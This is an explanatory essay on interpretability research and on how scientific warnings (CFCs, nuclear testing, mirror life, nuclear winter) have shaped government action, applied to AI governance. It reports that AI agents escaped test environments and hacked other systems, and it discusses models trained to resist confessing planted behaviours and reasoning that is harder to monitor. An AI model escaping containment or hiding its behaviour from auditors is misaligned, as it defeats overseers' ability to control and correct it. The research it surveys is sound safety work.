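In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known example of superposition, one that Cammarata had helped to discover. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in a newer open model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately.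 The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

Two other groups reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's workings as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Cammarata also contributed to a more technical study at Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers switched off the weakest 92 per cent of one model's neuron responses, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict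 with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage.

A model can be very hard to understand even when its neurons are understandable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each word or part of a word, and the largest needed about 286,000. At one description a second, a person would need more than three days to read about the neurons behind a single word in the largest model. AI agents could read the descriptions much faster, but people would then have to trust the agents' summaries.

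The direct evidence on safety is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had planted through extra training. Perhaps the most useful finding was that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared only to hide it. A company that relied on those methods could wrongly believe, and tell its customers, that the knowledge was gone.

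Nobody has yet found an unknown deceptive aim in a leading model by examining its neurons and then confirmed that the aim was there. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether interpretability methods work on companies' private designs, but expects that at least some do.

### A change of direction

Interpretability researchers themselves have given some support to the critics' doubts about full explanations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had mainly wanted to understand models completely, but now favours work that could help with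 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey says part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, looking inside models will become more valuable even if the tools don't improve, because the simpler alternatives will get worse.

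### Asking the experts

Few surveys have asked how much of the risk from AI depends on technical research. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical AI safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20 per cent. The second asked how likely it was that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would have the same result, and the median was 30 per cent.

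The first figure is lower, which suggests that some respondents doubted whether more research could prevent every such failure. But the sample was small, the respondents had chosen to work on the problem, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. "Too little" could also mean that they thought the field needed twice as much research or a hundred times as much.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 70 per cent of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. The survey's definition of safety research included some policy work, so these answers don't measure support for technical research alone.

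### What another year of research might add

It is too early to say that returns are diminishing across the field. At the start of 2026, auditors could still make large gains with little effort. Adding a helper model to an existing tool raised its success rate on AuditBench from about 35 to 58 per cent. But the gain largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Auditors may therefore have to keep improving just to keep up with the models they study. The case for diminishing returns is strongest for complete explanations of how models work, which two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

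Finding problems is only part of making a system safer, and there is much less evidence about how often developers fix the problems researchers find. Progress in finding problems would be fairly easy to measure. AuditBench's models are public, so researchers could test each year's tools on the same 56 models, with the same investigating agent and the same limit on its effort. They would also need new models that are harder to audit, because tool developers could otherwise build tools that work only on the old ones.

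## Whether knowledge of a danger changes what governments do

Researchers who find a problem in an AI model can report it to governments as well as to its developer, and governments have the power to make every developer act. Governments have sometimes restricted a technology after scientists explained its dangers, most successfully with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but scientists' warnings have also led governments to build weapons.

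### The ban on CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

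Manufacturers paid for newspaper advertisements that questioned the science. But spray cans were easy to change, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. Some companies began selling CFC-free products in the mid-1970s and advertised against their competitors. Almost every American company had switched by the time the government banned non-essential spray cans in 1978.

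Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and for a while further research made the danger look smaller. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont, the largest producer, then stopped paying for research on substitutes (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this, and nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause, but the ozone "hole" alarmed people far more than the prospect of a slow decline.

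In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and the company came to support international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think it also had good business reasons. The price of CFCs, after inflation, hadn't risen for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were still available. The American government was also threatening to act alone, and a treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too.

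On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Measurements soon confirmed that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica, and in March 1988 a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

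Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had discovered the danger of ozone-depleting chemicals and their production had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1974. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Hosansky (2021), in *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, reports that, according to another model, the Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. More than half of the health benefits came from later amendments to the treaty.

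These estimates probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved, because people would eventually have noticed the damage and responded. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a late response would have left people exposed for a long time. Even with the treaty, a 2022 assessment projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would not recover until about 2066. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather made the 2026 hole worse, but the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), says the long-term recovery is still on track.

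Without the discovery that CFCs could destroy ozone, nobody would have had a reason to give up these cheap gases, which seemed harmless. But the discovery was 13 years old when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and by then the largest CFC producer expected to profit from the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that science, politics and profit were all necessary. They doubted that climate negotiators would be as lucky, because the cost of cutting carbon emissions falls heavily on particular industries.

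### Fallout and the test ban

The United States at first denied that fallout from the Castle Bravo test had harmed people in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen credits the physicist Joseph Rotblat with proving that it had. Other researchers found that radioactive strontium, which the body treats like calcium, was building up in children's teeth in St Louis, thousands of miles from any Pacific test. Parents could object to this contamination without understanding the theory of deterrence.

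In 1957 Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. Nielsen believes the conferences helped make possible the treaties that have probably kept people alive. The conferences produced useful ideas. At a 1962 meeting, for example, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev later offered to accept three of them. But the Cuban missile crisis that October also gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to negotiate, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the conferences.

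The negotiators wanted to ban all tests but couldn't agree on how to detect the underground ones. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slip past each other, so they produce different patterns of waves. The patterns are hard to tell apart when the signal is weak, and weak earthquakes are very common. Cutting an explosion's power tenfold lowers its magnitude by roughly 0.75, and earthquakes at or above that lower magnitude are about 5.6 times as common as those at or above the original one.

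Suppose a country has 100 earthquakes a year that are at least as strong as the signal from a 10-kiloton test.

| Smallest test to detect | Earthquakes at least as strong | Unexplained if scientists identify 95% | Unexplained if they identify 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 kiloton | 560 | 28 | 6 |
| 0.1 kilotons | 3,160 | 158 | 32 |

Each unexplained signal could be a secret test, so a government that worries about small tests will want many inspections. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

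In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments could detect the banned tests from outside each other's borders, so none had to admit inspectors. They could also keep developing weapons, and the United States carried out roughly two thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing. The treaty sharply reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public but did little about the danger of nuclear war.

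Seismologists went on to solve most of the detection problem, partly with government funding for that purpose. A worldwide network of monitoring stations easily detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was weaker than one kiloton. A treaty banning all nuclear tests had opened for signature in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued that very small tests could still escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own weapons again. Better seismology removed one objection to a complete ban, but it couldn't make governments want one, and the treaty has never come into force. Most nuclear states nevertheless stopped testing in the 1990s.

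### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror-image form, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and several laboratories hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked people not to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It would struggle to digest most of the food around it, but the group thought it might live on nutrients that have no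 left- or right-handed form. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror life. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her attempt to build a mirror cell. Scientists and funders discussed the warning at a conference in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. No treaty forbids the work, so these steps depend on scientists and funders cooperating.

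Restraint has required little sacrifice so far because a mirror bacterium is perhaps ten years or more away, and no company sells anything that depends on one. Chemists can also keep making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Deciding where to stop is harder. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to assemble proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce, but building one would also complete one of the hardest steps toward a mirror cell. Some researchers think the danger is too remote to justify restricting work like this.

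The warning about mirror bacteria is an encouraging example of scientists foreseeing a danger and acting before anyone profited from it. It is weaker evidence of what governments would do if one of them badly wanted such a bacterium.

### From a warning to a weapon

Governments badly wanted the atomic bomb once they believed it would work. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on fission secret. A group in Paris refused and published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. That April two German scientists told their War Office that fission might produce an extremely powerful explosive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, cites a study that found Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success.

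Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. In response, Roosevelt created the Uranium Committee, which initially received $6,000 for experiments. In March 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made a more persuasive argument. They calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, rather than the tonnes others had imagined. The true amount was much larger, but an aircraft could still carry it. They also warned that such a bomb would kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

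The British government followed up the calculation, and its findings helped to persuade Roosevelt to approve a full effort in late 1941. German officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave the work a low priority. Both decisions depended heavily on whether the government thought a bomb was practical. Szilard's warning relied on the same physics as the case for building the bomb, so making the warning convincing also strengthened that case.

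In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. Nielsen writes that Rotblat was the only physicist who left the Manhattan Project once this became clear. The danger that had justified the project was gone, but by then the project had enormous factories and a weapon that might end the war with Japan.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The government consulted a committee of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed a crash programme to build one.

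The members of the General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb for moral and technical reasons. Most of them thought a weapon of unlimited destructive power could become a means of genocide. They also argued that the United States would be safe without a hydrogen bomb because it could answer a Soviet one with its large stock of atomic bombs. They doubted that the existing design would work. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, voted three to two against going ahead, with Henry Smyth in the majority.

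In January 1950, President Truman overruled the scientists who opposed building the hydrogen bomb. In a meeting of about seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build it, and his advisers said they could. A year later Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer later described as "technically sweet". The scientists' opposition largely faded, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

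More research may weaken the advice of those who argue that a weapon won't work, as it did here. The arguments about morality and deterrence were as good in 1951 as in 1949, but they had never persuaded Truman. Nobody knows whether restraint would have succeeded. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness.

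### Nuclear winter

By the 1980s both countries had tens of thousands of warheads. Scientists then discovered a danger that nobody had considered when the two countries built them. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and block sunlight for months or years. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. Later models that allowed for the warmth of the oceans predicted much less cooling, though still enough to ruin harvests. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how high.

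In theory, knowing about nuclear winter should have changed what governments did, because it meant that a country that destroyed its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack might still starve, even if nobody fired back. World stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and have since fallen to about 12,000. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, later said that knowing about nuclear winter had strongly motivated him.

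But Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and wanted better relations with the West, and the largest cuts came after the Cold War ended. The US Defense Department argued in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already supported. Sagan had suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. If fear of one had driven the cuts, the two countries should have tried to get below that level, but each has kept several thousand. The research may have helped leaders who already wanted to disarm, but it doesn't seem to have changed many minds.

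*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI's dangers are more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because they could spread through society in complicated and uncertain ways. If so, governments may find AI's dangers as easy to put off as nuclear winter.

### How a weapon becomes entrenched

People have the best chance of controlling a technology early, when they know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies, armies and voters have come to depend on it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

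Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a period when leaders seriously discussed radical plans to control the atomic bomb, including an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. But the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Secrecy and domestic politics also damaged the plan's chances. Each side then built laboratories, missile forces and alliances that relied on nuclear weapons, and giving up the weapons became harder every year.

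Many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that this belief helped to entrench the bomb, even though relying on nuclear weapons will lead to catastrophe in the long run. If deterrence has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 2 per cent chance of failing during a president's four-year term, which may look like an acceptable risk for avoiding ordinary wars, but a 39 per cent chance of failing within a century. Each president faces the same choice and can reasonably leave the problem to the next one, so better knowledge of the long-term risk may not change what any of them does.

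A few governments have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six and dismantled them around 1990, after the threats that prompted it to build them had receded and while its white minority government was preparing to give up power. But it had a small arsenal, no allies that relied on it and no nuclear-armed rival. Few AI developers or governments are in a comparable position.

### What tests of AI models have prompted

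Governments began asking for the results of AI safety tests before the tests had found much. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computing power than that, so the rule would not have covered them anyway.

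The Trump administration changed its approach after models became much better at hacking. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

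The timing suggests but doesn't prove that evidence of what models could do influenced the government. Outsiders can't easily judge whether officials are using test results well. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The European Union instead passed its AI Act in 2024, before most of the evidence described here existed, and gave companies time to prepare. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web explained these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic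 and OpenAI after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The European powers let officials act on test results, but they aren't evidence that such results persuaded anyone to pass a law. The planned investigations will be an early trial of these powers. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers what companies do inside their own test environments, where these incidents began.

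Both governments have so far put more effort into controlling the release of models than into controlling their creation. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly stopped the tests that spread fallout but let weapons development continue through underground tests. A 30-day wait before release is a small burden on a company and may well prevent some misuse, but it does much less to stop a model from escaping or causing harm before then.

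### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A country can give up the steps needed to make bomb material and still have nuclear power, but the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist design a poison. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

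Private ownership may matter less than it seems. The June withdrawal showed that a government can stop a company from offering a model, at least for a few weeks, and the companies that make the strongest models are few and easy to find. Copying is a more serious difference, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied and run wherever someone has enough computers.

Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make them. Hatz cites a study in which Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and controlling them does nothing about a model that has already leaked. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous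 model needs, whereas nobody has found a way to build a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

When factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected the gas in the air, traced it to the region and reported it, and emissions then fell. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, so inspectors would need access to data centres, or at least reliable records of how companies use their chips.

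Klyman and Piliero would rather limit how people use AI than try to prevent its spread. They point to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Neither side gave up any ships, and the agreement remained relevant as ships changed. Countries could similarly warn each other about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Such rules suit a technology whose spread can't be stopped, but they protect people only from those who follow them, so they would be little help against a small group with a copied model.

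Klyman and Piliero also want rivals to share safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that simple safety devices are easy to share, but that sharing complicated ones may require engineers to reveal how the weapon itself works, so the two sides need to trust each other. Much of AI safety probably has the same problem as the complicated devices, since a company can't fully explain how it makes a model safe without revealing something about how it trains the model.

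Hatz thinks the comparison is still worthwhile because people can learn from the differences as well as the similarities. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, is a reason not to propose an AI treaty that would preserve one country's lead. But there has been only one nuclear age, so historians can't test which decisions mattered.

DuPont is probably a better guide to commercial incentives than the Manhattan Project. Governments could restrain DuPont fairly easily because it was giving up a barely profitable product and had a more expensive one to sell instead. AI companies mainly sell their strongest models and have no such substitute for them. Safety research would make restraint much easier if it produced one, such as a system that did most of what customers wanted without the strongest models' dangerous abilities.
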